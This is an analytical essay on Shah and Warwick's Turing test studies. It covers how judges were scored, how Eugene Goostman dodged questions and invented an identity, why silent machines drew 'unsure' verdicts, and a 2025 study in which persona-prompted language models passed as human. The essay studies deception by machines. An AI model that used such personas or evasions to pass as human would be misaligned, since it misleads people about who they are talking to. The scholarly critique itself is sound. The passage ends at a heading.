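# Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick on lying, evasion and silence in Turing tests

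## How the tests were run and scored

In a Turing test, a person questions an unseen party by typing and then says whether that party was a human or a machine. Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick organised three public series of these tests in England, at the University of Reading in 2008, Bletchley Park in 2012 and the Royal Society in London in 2014. They then published many papers on the transcripts, including two about hidden parties that lie, dodge a question or type nothing. Shah, a research fellow at Coventry University, designed all three experiments, according to *Huma Shah*, Cambridge University Press's page about her. The author note to Shah and Warwick (2016), *Can you tell the difference between human and machine?*, lists Warwick as an emeritus professor at Coventry who had also been a visiting professor of cybernetics.

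The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the game in a 1950 paper to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too meaningless to discuss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* explains that a hidden machine tries to make the interrogator (or judge) conclude that it is the person, while a hidden person tries to help the judge identify the machine. Turing later said that the machine "has to try and pretend to be a man" and that a considerable part of a jury with no expertise in machines must be taken in by the pretence.

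The game's structure therefore rewards deception, since nobody checks the answers for truth. Warwick and Shah (2015) say in *Can machines think?* that what counts in the Royal Society tests is whether a reply is the sort a human might give. A program has no home town or age, and a judge is likely to ask about both, so its developers usually invent them. Eugene Goostman, the best performer of 2014, claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. There are odd exceptions, such as Elbot, another regular entrant, which plays a robot and says so. Several judges still failed to mark it as a machine.

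### Two formats and a five-minute limit

Turing's paper contains two versions of the game. In the simultaneous comparison test, one judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine at the same time, in two message boxes side by side on a screen. In the one-to-one test, the judge questions a single hidden entity. Shah calls this the viva voce test, using Turing's own name for it. In their 2014 conference paper *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues trace it to Turing's remark that examiners already play the game with one player left out, to learn whether somebody understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

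Each test lasted five minutes, the length Turing had mentioned. A sentence still half-typed when time ran out never reached the other side, and nobody could alter a sentence after sending it. In the comparison test, the judge had to split the five minutes between two conversations, and could do so unevenly. One judge at Bletchley Park typed seven messages to the machine and three to the human beside it, then marked both as human. Judges in these studies therefore based their verdicts on very little text, often half a dozen lines from each side.

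Shah and colleagues expected the comparison test to be harder for a machine, since the judge can compare its reply with a human's reply to the same question. They ran both formats at Bletchley Park partly to test this expectation.

### What the judges and the hidden humans knew

According to Warwick and Shah's (2016) *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, the organisers of the Royal Society tests told every judge beforehand that each pair consisted of one human and one machine, and asked the judges to confirm by email that they had understood. The judges did not know which side of the screen was which, and the organisers told them nothing else about the hidden parties except that these might include children and non-native speakers of English. The judges could raise any topic as long as they were courteous.

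The judges gave a separate verdict on each party, and the score sheet allowed answers that contradicted their briefing. Some judges marked both parties as human or both as machines, although they knew this could not be right.

Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, describe telling judges that each pair contains one human and one machine as the general practice in their two-entity tests. The 2008 event does not fit this description well. According to Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, the organisers included control pairs of two humans or two machines without telling the judges, to catch anyone who automatically answered "one human, one machine" every time. Bletchley Park also had such pairs. Deducing that one entity must be the machine because the other was plainly human was safe in 2014, but at either of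 these events it could lead to a wrong answer even when the judge had identified the human correctly.

The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves, but not to reveal their identity or personal details. At the Royal Society, they offered no payment or other incentive to behave in a particular way. The hidden humans were allowed to lie. Warwick and Shah wrote in their 2015 conference paper, *Intelligent Agents*, that a hidden human "can fabricate, if that is their preferred response strategy". At Bletchley Park, the organisers also asked these volunteers not to help the machines by sounding like one, and gave them an example to avoid, a real program's line about being unable to deal with "that syntactic variant yet". Judges who learned that they had guessed wrong sometimes asked whether the humans had been told to act like machines. According to an account on the Cambridge University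 Press blog, they had not.

This role is looser than the one Turing wrote, in which the human tries to help the judge. A volunteer who has to withhold personal details has a reason to dodge the questions strangers ask first, about names, jobs and homes, so a dodged question is weaker evidence of a machine than a judge might suppose.

### The three events

The Reading tests of October 2008 were the final of the 18th Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs. Thirteen machines first took one-to-one tests online. The organisers invited the six with the best scores for conversational ability, and five took part in the final: Elbot, Eugene Goostman, Brother Jerome, Jabberwacky and Ultra Hal. The final had 24 judges. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, count 96 tests in the final. Sixty of them paired a machine with a human,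 twelve for each machine, which leaves 36 control pairs.

Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing had worked, held its tests on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of his birth. Thirty judges and five machines took part in 180 tests:

- 60 comparisons of a machine with a human
- 30 comparisons of two humans
- 30 comparisons of two machines
- 30 one-to-one tests of a machine
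- 30 one-to-one tests of a human

The papers give different numbers of hidden humans. *Intelligent Agents* gives 25, whereas Warwick and Shah's later essay, *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, gives 30 for each of the Bletchley Park and Royal Society events. The design of the tests shows that 25 is correct. The day had five sessions of six rounds, and each round ran six tests at once, which together needed five humans and five machines. Each volunteer served for one session, so the five sessions needed 25 volunteers. The essay's figure is probably a slip, since the 2014 conference paper has the phrase "30 hidden entities", meaning the 25 people plus the five machines.

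The Royal Society event, on 6 and 7 June 2014, dropped the one-to-one format and the control pairs. Thirty judges each held five comparison tests, one with each machine, making 150 in all. Thirty hidden humans took part this time, five in each of six sessions. The machines were the same five as at Bletchley Park: Eugene Goostman, Elbot, JFred, Ultra Hal and Cleverbot. Turing had written of an "average interrogator", and the organisers looked for a broad mix of people, but the panel included a Fellow of the Royal Society, three professors, a lord and two actors. Warwick and Shah concede that the panel was better educated than the average interrogator Turing had in mind.

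### From "70 per cent" to a pass mark

At all three events, a judge could give one of three verdicts on a hidden entity: human, machine or unsure. A judge who chose "machine" also gave a mark from 0 to 100 for how humanlike the conversation had been. A judge who chose "human" also guessed the person's sex, age group and whether they were a native speaker of English, but a wrong guess about these did not count as an error. The two papers on the Royal Society tests contradict each other about what the judge could see before deciding. According to *Can machines think?*, the judge could look over both complete transcripts. According to the paper on the human viewpoint, the screen cut off after five minutes and the judge had to go by first impressions.

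Warwick and Shah take their pass mark from a prediction Turing made in 1950. He wrote that in about fifty years machines would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes of questions, would have at best a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification". Warwick and Shah conclude that a machine passes if judges are wrong at least 30% of the time, though whether Turing meant to set a pass mark at all is disputed. They count any verdict other than the right identification as wrong, so a judge who ticks "unsure" gives the machine a point, just as one who ticks "human" does. They set the threshold at three or more points out of every ten.

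Suppose that ten judges question a machine, and two mark it as human, two as unsure and six as a machine. Shah and Warwick's rule counts the unsure marks as well as the human ones, so the machine scores four out of ten and passes. If only the human marks counted, it would score two and fail. Under their rule, a machine could pass without convincing any judge that it was human, if three were unsure and seven identified it correctly.

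Warwick and Shah call their reading strict, and it is strict in not counting cases where the judge mistook the human for a machine. The philosopher Saul Traiger has read "right identification" as requiring the judge to get both parties right, which would count those cases in the machine's favour. Including them would have raised Eugene Goostman's 2014 score from ten wrong identifications in thirty to thirteen, or 43%. But the treatment of "unsure" is generous to the machine, because a judge without that option would have had to guess, and would sometimes have guessed right.

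How much the unsure marks matter is plain from the published results, with the missing counts filled in by arithmetic:

| Tests | Number | "Human" | "Unsure" | Score without unsure | Score with unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, one-to-one, all machines | 30 | 5 | 2 | 16.67% | 23.33% |
| Bletchley Park, comparison with a human, all machines | 60 | 8 | 0 | 13.33% | 13.33% |
| Royal Society, Eugene Goostman | 30 | 6 | 4 | 20% | 33% |
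| Royal Society, Cleverbot | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 7% |

Shah and colleagues concluded from the Bletchley Park figures that the comparison test was almost twice as hard for a machine. That conclusion depends on two unsure marks. Without them, the gap is about three percentage points, based on counts of five and eight, and could easily be due to chance. These figures therefore do little to support the hypothesis, though it may well be true.

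Eugene Goostman's 33%, which the organisers announced as the first pass of a Turing test, depends on counting the unsure marks. The split between six and four is slightly uncertain, because *Can machines think?* records one judge, who asked the program its height and weight, as marking it human, while the later essay records the same judge as unsure. Either way, the total is ten, and the score is below 30% without the unsure marks.

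Shah and Warwick do not seem to have scored this way from the start. In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (2010), they reported that no machine reached 30% at Reading in 2008. But Brother Jerome drew four unsure verdicts in its twelve tests there, which makes 33% under the later rule, so the 2010 paper must have left such verdicts out.

The same is probably true of the headline figure in Shah's doctoral thesis, where the interest in deception began. Shah (2010), in *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests*, found that machines deceived the judges in five of 60 simultaneous comparisons with a human (8.33%). If those five were all outright "human" verdicts, adding Brother Jerome's four unsure marks alone would raise the total to nine, or 15%.

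Shah treats detecting deception as the crux of Turing's experiment, partly for practical reasons. Programs such as CyberLover, built to steal identities and defraud the people who talked to them, were already operating in internet chatrooms, and she argued that staging Turing's two tests could help reduce that risk. The link is reasonable, but a rate measured on judges does not carry over directly to chatrooms, because her judges knew that some of the parties they questioned were machines, while CyberLover's targets had no such warning.

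## Conversations with lies and dodged questions

Shah's thesis counted how often machines deceived the judges. In *Effects of lying in practical Turing tests*, Warwick and Shah (2014) examined how a hidden party's individual lies and truths affect the judge's verdict. They went through transcripts from the 2012 tests at Bletchley Park one by one, identified different types of lying by humans and machines, and compared each with the judge's verdict. They retold two of the cases in *Intelligent Agents* and again in their later essay, *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*. The account below follows those retellings.

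### A false footballer and a person with no name

In the first case, the judge took more than a minute to respond to the hidden human's greeting. When the judge asked how they were feeling, the human complained of feeling "a little rejected". The judge apologised and promised that it would not happen again. The human replied that it already had, and a minute later the judge admitted lying. The judge then asked whether the human was following Euro 2012, the European football championship under way that month. The human claimed to be following it closely, and to be the Portuguese footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The judge correctly marked this person as human.

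Warwick and Shah call the claim a white lie that did no harm. In their view, the plain yes to a specific question seems to have satisfied the judge, and the joke probably settled the verdict. But the judge may have decided earlier. The complaints about slow replies depended on the timing of the judge's messages and on a promise the judge had just broken, so a developer would find them hard to script in advance. Neither retelling reports the reason the judge gave.

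The second hidden human told the judge almost nothing. When the judge asked for a name, this person replied "I do not have a name". The judge asked about school or work, and the human did not recall doing either. The human also had no plans for the weekend. The judge mentioned being at Bletchley Park that day and in Sevenoaks, a town in Kent, the next, and asked "have you been to either before?" The human replied "I haven't been to either". Time ran out after the judge asked for the square root of 7, and the judge marked the human as a machine.

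Warwick and Shah describe the human's denial about Bletchley Park as clearly incorrect, since the human was sitting there. They add that the human may have thought the question was about earlier visits and believed the answer. The judge's question ended with "before", which supports this reading. They think the human took the protection of personal identity too far by not giving a name. They find the verdict defensible, given how little the replies revealed.

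A strange answer about the venue did not always lead a judge to decide that the speaker was a machine. At the Royal Society in 2014, a judge asked a hidden man how his experience there had been, and the man asked what the Royal Society was. Warwick and Shah think he must have known, since he was inside its imposing building. After the judge explained, the man said it was great fun and asked about the judge's hobbies, and the judge marked him as human.

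### Which of these statements were lies?

Warwick and Shah say that lying can range from a white lie, through an unintentional lie, to a complete untruth. These categories fit poorly with the philosophical work they cite. In his 2009 article *What Is Lying?*, Don Fallis defines a liar as someone who states something to somebody, believes it to be false, and believes that people in that conversation should not say what they believe to be false. Thomas Carson's 2006 definition is similar, but requires that the speaker vouch for the truth of the statement and that it actually be false.

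A joke like the Ronaldo claim is not a lie by either definition, because the human presumably did not expect the judge to believe it and was not vouching for it. An "unintentional lie" is a contradiction, because a liar has to believe the statement is false. The second human's answer was sincere if they thought the judge was asking about earlier visits, and also true if this was their first visit.

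The claim to have no name is harder to classify. The speaker knew it was false, but it may have been a stiff way of declining to answer. Most people would hear it as a refusal in ordinary conversation, but the judge in a Turing test had some reason to believe it, since a machine might have no name.

Neither case therefore contains a clear lie. Warwick and Shah pass over a better candidate in the 2014 transcripts, where a hidden man whom they describe as senior gave his age as 26. If that description belongs to the right person, he lied about his age. By their account, the judge still marked him as human.

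Fallis's third condition is also difficult to apply. The hidden humans had permission to make things up, so a volunteer could reasonably think that the usual rule against false statements did not apply, just as it does not apply in a bluffing game. On that view, even the man's false age would not be a lie. But the judges had not heard what the organisers told the volunteers, and may have expected honest answers.

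A scripted program does not meet these definitions for a simpler reason. Eugene Goostman had no beliefs about its origin, so it could not believe its claim to come from Odessa was false. Its developers, Vladimir Veselov and his team, knew the claim was false and wrote it for judges to believe. If anybody lied, it was the developers, though they never spoke to the judges they were misleading. It is still fair to call the program's statements deceptive, since they were written to mislead and sometimes did.

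### How Eugene Goostman avoided questions

Many of the program's replies contained no false claim at all. They simply avoided the question, and three conversations show how this worked.

At Bletchley Park, a judge introduced herself as Cathy. The program said its name was Eugene, which people in Russia and Ukraine shorten to Zhenya. She asked whether it came from either area. It replied "Agree" and called the conversation fruitful, then said the opposite when she asked whether it really thought so. It asked about her speciality, and when she asked about its own, it asked where she was from. She replied "The universe and you?", and the program complained that she was putting tricky questions to "little poor Jewish boys". She never learned its origin or speciality, but she marked it as definitely human. Warwick and Shah credit this result to the program's ploy of changing the subject by asking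 another question, though they admit that its reply about its origin was a little off.

The complaint about poor Jewish boys was a stock line. The program used it again in 2014, after a judge asked only what was happening with it. That judge took the program for a teenage girl.

In the second conversation, at the Royal Society, the judge asked a series of short factual questions. The program gave a height, a sex and an age, but would not give a weight, citing its grandfather's advice against volunteering information. It flatly refused to state its qualifications. It also asked where the judge was from and what the judge did for a living, but the judge ignored both questions. According to the later essay, the judge stuck to this line of questioning and ended up unsure.

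*Can machines think?*, which gives the conflicting verdict of "human", also explains the conversation differently. Warwick and Shah write that the judge at first ignored the program's questions but eventually gave in and responded. The transcript they print contains no such response, so they may have attached the comments to the wrong conversation. Either way, their two explanations of the transcript are incompatible, which is a reason for caution about their other readings.

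In the third conversation, a judge asked what the program had eaten for breakfast. It called the question provocative, refused to answer and asked about her work. She said she was an actress and writer. It offered to read her books if they were not too tedious. When she called this rude, it told her to calm down. It answered a question directly only at the end, when she asked where it was from and it said Odessa. She marked it as a human whose first language was not English.

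The hidden woman in the same test was much more forthcoming. The judge asked for her worst memory, and she described doing badly in her GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. When the judge asked whether she had failed, she said that some grades were good and others quite bad. The judge marked her as definitely a machine. Warwick and Shah find nothing wrong with her replies except that they were perhaps a bit dull, while the quarrel with the program was more eventful.

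They conclude from such cases that controlling the conversation is an important tool for a machine because it puts the judge on the defensive. Coventry University's press release *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges* also describes steering the conversation as one of the program's ploys, and notes that real people do the same. The idea is plausible for a five-minute test. Each counter-question uses up time and gives the judge something to talk about other than the program, so the program has fewer questions to answer.

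*No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) traces the technique to Eliza, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Eliza repeated the user's words with the pronouns changed and occasionally added a stock phrase. Goostman's replies show signs of the same method. When one judge joked about being born to ask questions, Goostman wrote "So what that you were born to do it" and asked about the judge's job.

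### Why reticence hurt a human

The human who claimed to have no name was about as reticent as Goostman, yet the judge took that human for a machine. Warwick and Shah attribute this to the human's evasiveness, which blocked the flow of the conversation. When the program refused to answer, it usually offered an excuse, a joke or a new question, so the judge had something to respond to. The human asked one question back, about the judge's weekend, but otherwise left the judge to keep the conversation going.

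The content of the refusals probably mattered too. A boy who follows his grandfather's advice about strangers is recognisably human, even if the advice is odd, while a speaker with no name and no memory of school or work sounds like a machine. The organisers' request to conceal personal details made it easy for the volunteer to sound this way. The volunteer could have invented a name, but had to think of that while typing to a stranger, whereas Goostman's developers had written its character in advance.

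A program that dodged a question about its name could also leave a judge undecided. In a 2014 test that Warwick and Shah describe in their paper on the human viewpoint, a judge called Daphne asked Elbot, a program that plays a robot, for its name. Elbot went back to an earlier remark about love. When she asked again, it told her to call it whatever she wished, though it had to stick with "E7". The human paired with Elbot said her name was Patricia. Daphne marked Patricia as human and was unsure about Elbot.

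Warwick and Shah's explanation in terms of control is hard to reconcile with their work on misjudged humans. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* analyses a selection of the 2012 conversations in which judges took people for machines. Warwick was one of the hidden humans at Bletchley Park, and none of his six judges marked him as human. In one conversation, he turned a judge's "I'm good" into a reference to *The Good Life*, a British television comedy that the judge did not seem to know. In another test, a man steered a teenage judge towards the film *Ghost in the Shell*, and Warwick and Shah suggest that she may have marked him as a machine because he dominated the conversation. *Can machines think?* credits Goostman's success to trying to control the conversation, but a few pages later it lists the same habit among those likely to make a judge mistake a human for a machine.

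Their treatment of humour has the same problem. They believe the Ronaldo joke helped convince a judge that its author was human. In 2014, a judge asked a hidden woman how many left hands she had, and she answered that she had the same number as right hands. The judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah suggest that her joke counted against her because judges tend to associate humour with machines. Both readings could be right if the effect depends on the joke or the judge, but an explanation that fits either verdict afterwards can't be used to predict the next one.

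### Selected conversations and missing comparisons

Warwick and Shah admit that their account of the judges' reasoning is partly guesswork. They also chose many of their transcripts based on the judges' verdicts. In every conversation in their *Good Machine Performance in Turing's Imitation Game* (2014), a machine fooled the judge, though that paper does include feedback from the judges. *Can machines think?* prints the ten tests in which judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine and omits the twenty in which they succeeded.

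This matters because a tactic that appears in every success may also appear in every failure. Goostman asks where the judge is from in all ten printed conversations, and it may well have asked the same in most of the other twenty. If so, the question does not explain why the ten judges were fooled. Warwick and Shah do say that the program was often less successful when the judge dominated the conversation throughout, which is the right sort of comparison, but they give no counts. A judge who suspects a machine may also press harder, so dominance could be a result of suspicion as well as a cause of the correct verdict.

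The evidence on lying lacks a comparison with honest answers to similar questions. To find out whether a false answer changes the verdict, researchers would have to classify the replies in all the conversations as true, false or evasive without knowing the verdicts, then compare how often each kind preceded a mistaken verdict. Even then, the request to conceal personal details would distort the result for humans. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign volunteers to answer honestly, lie or dodge the questions.

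The one check on whether a judge's mistake was a personal quirk came from Turing Education Day, where an audience analysed one of the comparison tests from Bletchley Park. More than 30% of them made the same identification errors as the original judge, so the conversations evidently misled a good share of readers. Still, the majority did not repeat the judge's errors, and the result does not show how much of the effect came from a lie or an evasion rather than from everything else in the text.

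In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a controlled comparison using large language models instead of scripted programs. In each five-minute test, the judge had to choose which party was the person, with no "unsure" option, so a model indistinguishable from a human would win half the time. In some tests, the models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In others, they had instructions only to convince the judge that they were human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its tests with the character and 36% without it, while Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with it and 38% without. These results support Warwick and Shah's belief that having a character helped Goostman. They could not test this themselves because Goostman always had the same character. However, the character also changed how the models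 wrote, so the gain cannot be attributed to false claims about identity alone.

### Advice to designers

In *Intelligent Agents*, Warwick and Shah advise people who build conversational programs, such as the customer service agents that companies like Ikea were putting on their websites. They say developers should not assume that users know particular facts or can always state clearly what they want. Agents should therefore ask more questions, so that users can explain what they need. This advice is sensible, but it owes little to Goostman's success. Goostman asked questions to avoid answering, and a customer asking about a late delivery would soon give up on an agent that did the same.

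Their last recommendation is to prepare for mischievous users who lie to confuse the agent. The judges provide some evidence for this. One opened a conversation at Bletchley Park by saying that the World Cup was on that week, when the tournament was Euro 2012. Warwick and Shah wonder whether this was a mistake or a deliberate lie to test the hidden party. The judge later asked "What did I say was on this week?", which suggests a memory test, whether or not the false name was deliberate. The hidden human answered that it was the football World Cup. The judge correctly marked him as human but thought he was a woman.

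## Conversations in which the machine said nothing

In a few Turing tests, the machine sent the judge nothing, or almost nothing. Warwick and Shah report these cases in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, whose title refers to the right under the US Constitution not to testify against oneself. They use the cases to argue that a machine could pass a Turing test by staying silent.

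The paper includes six transcripts, but only four record a machine failing to reply in a real test. Warwick and Shah write in the abstract that the judge in each transcript could not make the right identification. This claim can only apply to these four, since the first conversation never took place and the paper gives no verdict for the second.

### An invented refusal and a repeated question

In the invented conversation, a judge asks a hidden entity its age five times. The entity first calls the question a bit rude, then refuses to answer, saying that age is irrelevant, and then sends three blank lines. Warwick and Shah suggest that the entity could be a program with the personality of a middle-aged person who is sensitive about their age. They ask what would happen if the refusal went on for another five minutes and the judge still could not decide.

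The invented conversation opens with "Good day" at 10:58 in the morning, as does the real Cleverbot conversation that Shah and Warwick print soon afterwards, so they probably based one on the other. But the invented entity explains its refusal before it goes quiet, so the judge can take the blank lines as part of that refusal. No machine in the real cases gave such a reason.

Warwick and Shah expect readers to object that no real judge would keep repeating a question, so they print the second transcript as a counterexample. At the 2006 Loebner Prize, the science journalist Duncan Graham-Rowe asked the program Jabberwacky "Is it safe?" four times. The line comes from the film *Marathon Man*, in which Laurence Olivier keeps asking Dustin Hoffman the same question.

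Graham-Rowe's own article on the contest, *How To Be Human* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), includes more of the exchange. The program, called Joan, answered him every time, first with "Probably", then with a question, then with "Of course" and "Yes". When he asked if it was sure, it said that was easy at 26 years old. A few lines later it gave its age as 9,432. Conversations that year lasted 25 minutes, so repeating a question took up a much smaller share of a judge's time than it would in a five-minute test.

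The example shows that a real judge may repeat a question, but it contains no silence. None of the four judges who faced silence repeated a question. They greeted the machine again, changed the subject, teased it or asked whether something was broken.

### The four real cases

The most recent case is a test of Cleverbot at the Royal Society on 7 June 2014. Cleverbot answers with lines that people have typed to it online. The judge sent six messages, and the transcript shows a blank after each one. The judge began with a greeting, then asked whether no response was an answer and whether they were speaking the wrong language. The next two messages were "silence is golden" and "shhh". The last one complimented Cleverbot on its great conversation. The judge recorded being unsure whether it was a human or a machine.

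In the message box beside it, the same judge was having a fluent conversation with a hidden human and correctly marked them as human. The judge knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, and so could have worked out that the silent party was the machine. Warwick and Shah report that the judge still insisted on being unsure.

They do not give the judge's reason. The judge may have thought that each verdict should rest only on what that party had typed. The score sheet may also have influenced the verdict, since a "machine" verdict required a mark for the conversation and there was nothing to mark. Daphne's verdicts on Elbot and Patricia in Warwick and Shah's paper on the human viewpoint followed the same pattern, although Elbot had replied to everything she typed.

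The other three cases all involve Brother Jerome, at Reading on 12 October 2008, with a different judge each time. The first, a consultant with Microsoft, was the most accurate judge of the event. He opened with "wotcha, how's it going?" and, when nothing came back, typed "hello?" After a blank line, the program told him not to mind it, as it was "just messing with your head". He typed "grr", then asked how its day had been so far, whether it was finding this interesting and whether it was still there. More than two and a half minutes later he received another blank line, followed by "So far but no further? What of the future, do you think?"

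The second judge, a teenage boy, asked whether the hidden party had ever listened to Mozart and how the music made it feel. He got a blank line. He asked whether it had written something that he couldn't see, and then whether it was having computer trouble. Brother Jerome never sent any text, and the judge stopped typing about halfway through the test.

The third judge was a Chinese man whose first language was not English. He greeted the hidden party and received a single full stop. He asked whether it could teach him the difference between a computer and a human, and it replied "Tell me more..." He answered that if it was a computer, it should be the one to tell him more. After that he received only blanks, even though he pointed out that it had sent "a blank line" and said hello again.

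All four judges gave the verdict "unsure". The table sets out what they had to go on.

| Machine and start time | Messages from the judge | Text from the machine | Judge's written comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, 2014, 10:58 | 6 | None | None reported |
| Brother Jerome, 2008, 12:34 | 6 | Two replies | "test failed technical issues" |
| Brother Jerome, 2008, 13:12 | 3 | None | None |
| Brother Jerome, 2008, 13:21 | 5 | A full stop and one short reply | "I don't get enough replied information" |

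The machine was therefore completely silent in only two of the four conversations. In the other two, the judge received a little text but still could not or would not decide.

### What went wrong with the machines

Early in the paper, Warwick and Shah suspect that the machine or the communications failed. Later they state outright that technical problems kept both machines from responding. They do not say what the problems were, but the transcripts contain several signs that they are right.

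The timing is the clearest of these. In Brother Jerome's second and third conversations, five of the six blank lines came 31 or 32 seconds after the judge's message. Such a regular delay suggests that some part of the software timed out after about half a minute without a reply and sent an empty message. In the first conversation, the program's last line repeats the words "so far" from a question the judge had asked nearly four minutes earlier, so it was probably still processing his messages but sending its answers very late. Its line about messing with his head also contained stray backslashes before the apostrophes, a notation from computer code that should not have reached the screen.

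Cleverbot's blank replies look different because each has the same timestamp, to the second, as the judge's message. Either the program immediately returned an empty reply or the log recorded a missing reply that way. The two machines probably had different faults.

The fault in 2008 must have been in Brother Jerome or its connection, because Jabberwacky was working during the same session. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) show it chatting to a judge called Linda at 12:34, while the Microsoft consultant was waiting for Brother Jerome. It sent her twelve replies in five minutes, most of them within ten seconds. It claimed to be a human from California who made software, then started talking about tacos, and she told it that it wasn't making much sense. Jabberwacky was also replying normally at 13:12, when the teenager got nothing from Brother Jerome.

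The message system made such a fault harder to recognise. Shah (2009), in *2008 Loebner Prize*, explains that the 2006 contest sent text character by character, while the organisers at Reading had a new link built that sent whole messages. Judges could not see whether the other party was typing, so a long wait could mean a slow human. In the transcript that Warwick and Shah print, the hidden woman took 83 seconds to say that she had done badly in her GCSEs.

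The blank lines, however, gave the judges a clue that real silence would not have given. The Chinese judge plainly saw one arrive, and the teenager's question about invisible writing suggests that he did too. An empty message looks like a malfunction, whereas a person who has decided not to answer sends no message. A machine designed to stay silent would presumably send nothing either, so judges might react to it differently.

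### How much four unsure verdicts can show

Brother Jerome's four unsure verdicts in 12 tests give it a score of 33% under Warwick and Shah's rule, just above their 30% mark. The paper prints only three of the four conversations and does not make clear whether replies also went missing in the fourth. Without the three printed cases, the machine would have one unsure verdict in nine tests, or 11%, so most of its score came from missing replies. Half of Cleverbot's score in 2014 did too, since the silent conversation accounts for one of its two unsure verdicts in 30 tests.

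Twelve tests is also a very small sample. Each verdict accounts for more than eight percentage points, and with one fewer unsure mark Brother Jerome would have scored 25%. Shah accepts a *Guardian* journalist's point that the sample was small, and says more time and money would have allowed a much larger one. She adds that earlier Loebner contests used even fewer tests, with nine per machine in 2003 and four in each year from 2004 to 2007.

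The scores also had little to do with how well the machines talked. Warwick and Shah describe Brother Jerome and Cleverbot as the weakest conversationalists at their events. Elbot won the 2008 prize after three of its 12 judges took it for a human, fewer than the four who were unsure about Brother Jerome.

Warwick and Shah say that, as far as they know, no judge has ever marked a silent machine as either a human or a machine. The four transcripts fit this, but Warwick and Shah do not say how many silent conversations they know of, or whether they searched the records of all three events for them.

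Four verdicts are too few to establish how judges in general would respond to a silent party. If half of all judges would choose "unsure", four in a row would still all do so about one time in 16. If only three in ten would choose it, this would happen less than once in a hundred times, which seems to favour the idea that silence leaves a good share of judges undecided.

However, that calculation wrongly treats the four cases as independent. Three came from one machine with one fault, within an hour of each other in a single session. The judges shared a room with spectators, so some judges may have heard that Brother Jerome was having trouble.

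The verdicts are also poor evidence of deception. The Microsoft consultant's comment suggests he considered the test invalid, and "unsure" was the natural box to tick because the score sheet had no option for a test that had broken down. The Chinese judge said he had too little information, and Warwick and Shah themselves write that he "was not fooled". These judges were declining to guess, but Warwick and Shah score their marks in the same way as the mark from the judge who questioned Goostman about its height and weight, if that judge was indeed unsure after a full conversation.

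The papers also describe no hidden human who stayed silent for a whole test, so we can't tell whether silence makes a machine harder to distinguish from a person. Judges might be just as unsure about a silent human, or they might assume that a real volunteer would eventually type something and conclude that anyone who stays silent is a machine.

The closest human equivalents were people who said very little, and they did badly. In another of Warwick and Shah's 2014 conversations, a judge called Jane asked a hidden human for their name. The human typed that they didn't know, and gave the same answer when she asked again a few minutes later. They did remember Jane's name, and said they liked living in London because there was a lot to do. Jane marked them as a machine and gave them 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah attributed her verdict partly to the terse replies.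 Jane could count those odd replies against the speaker, whereas Cleverbot's judge had only blank lines.

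## The argument that a silent machine could pass, and the objections

Warwick and Shah could have set aside the four silent or nearly silent conversations as spoiled tests. Instead, in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, Warwick and Shah use them to argue that the Turing test has a serious flaw. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A machine passes if at least 30% of judges fail to identify it correctly.
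2. A judge who marks a machine "unsure" has failed to identify it.
3. A silent machine gives judges nothing to go on, so many of them will be unsure.
4. A silent machine can therefore pass.
5. A rock is silent too, and rocks do not think, so passing cannot show that a machine thinks.

They point out that the strategy is trivial to program, and that one could even take the computer away. They leave open whether a machine that passes by ordinary conversation thinks.

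The argument reduces the test to absurdity, and Warwick and Shah blame the test. But the absurd result also depends on the 30% mark and on counting "unsure" as a failure by the judge. Anyone who rejects either scoring rule can accept Turing's game and still deny that the rock passes.

### Refusing a rude question

Warwick and Shah also suggest in the paper that an intelligent machine might decide not to answer a question because it was rude or inane, and they ask whether the truly intelligent machine is the one that knows when and why to be silent. Silence would then be a sign of intelligence, whereas the argument about the rock depends on silence not being a sign of anything.

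A rock is silent whatever anyone asks it, so a machine would show judgement only by answering ordinary questions and ignoring offensive ones. A judge could notice this only if the machine talked for much of the test, so the idea doesn't support the claim that a machine could pass by total silence. It does raise the fair question of whether judges should hold a refusal against a machine, since people refuse to answer questions too.

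Warwick and Shah also suggest that the machine could announce in its first message that it was taking the Fifth. They wonder whether a judge would see this as a trick by a clever machine or as a human reply. None of their transcripts contains such an announcement, and a machine that made one would give the judge a sentence to assess.

### Did Turing set a pass mark?

Warwick and Shah take the 30% mark from a sentence in Turing's paper that begins "I believe that in about fifty years' time", which reads most naturally as a forecast of what computers would manage by about 2000. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, say that using the sentence as a scoring rule misinterprets it. They find a different standard elsewhere in the paper, where Turing introduces the game with a man who pretends to be a woman, then asks whether the interrogator would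 "decide wrongly as often" once a machine took the man's place. On their reading, a machine passes if judges are no better at identifying it than at identifying the man.

Warwick and Shah do not answer this objection, and their own pass marks differ slightly. A machine needs 30% or more in the paper on silence, but more than 30% in *Can machines think?*

A different pass mark would make it harder, but not impossible, for a silent machine to pass. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the game with a man and a woman, the judges were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. To match the man, a machine would have to make judges fail in about 57% of its tests. A silent machine could still do that if most judges ticked "unsure" and each "unsure" counted as a failure.

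### Is an unsure judge wrong?

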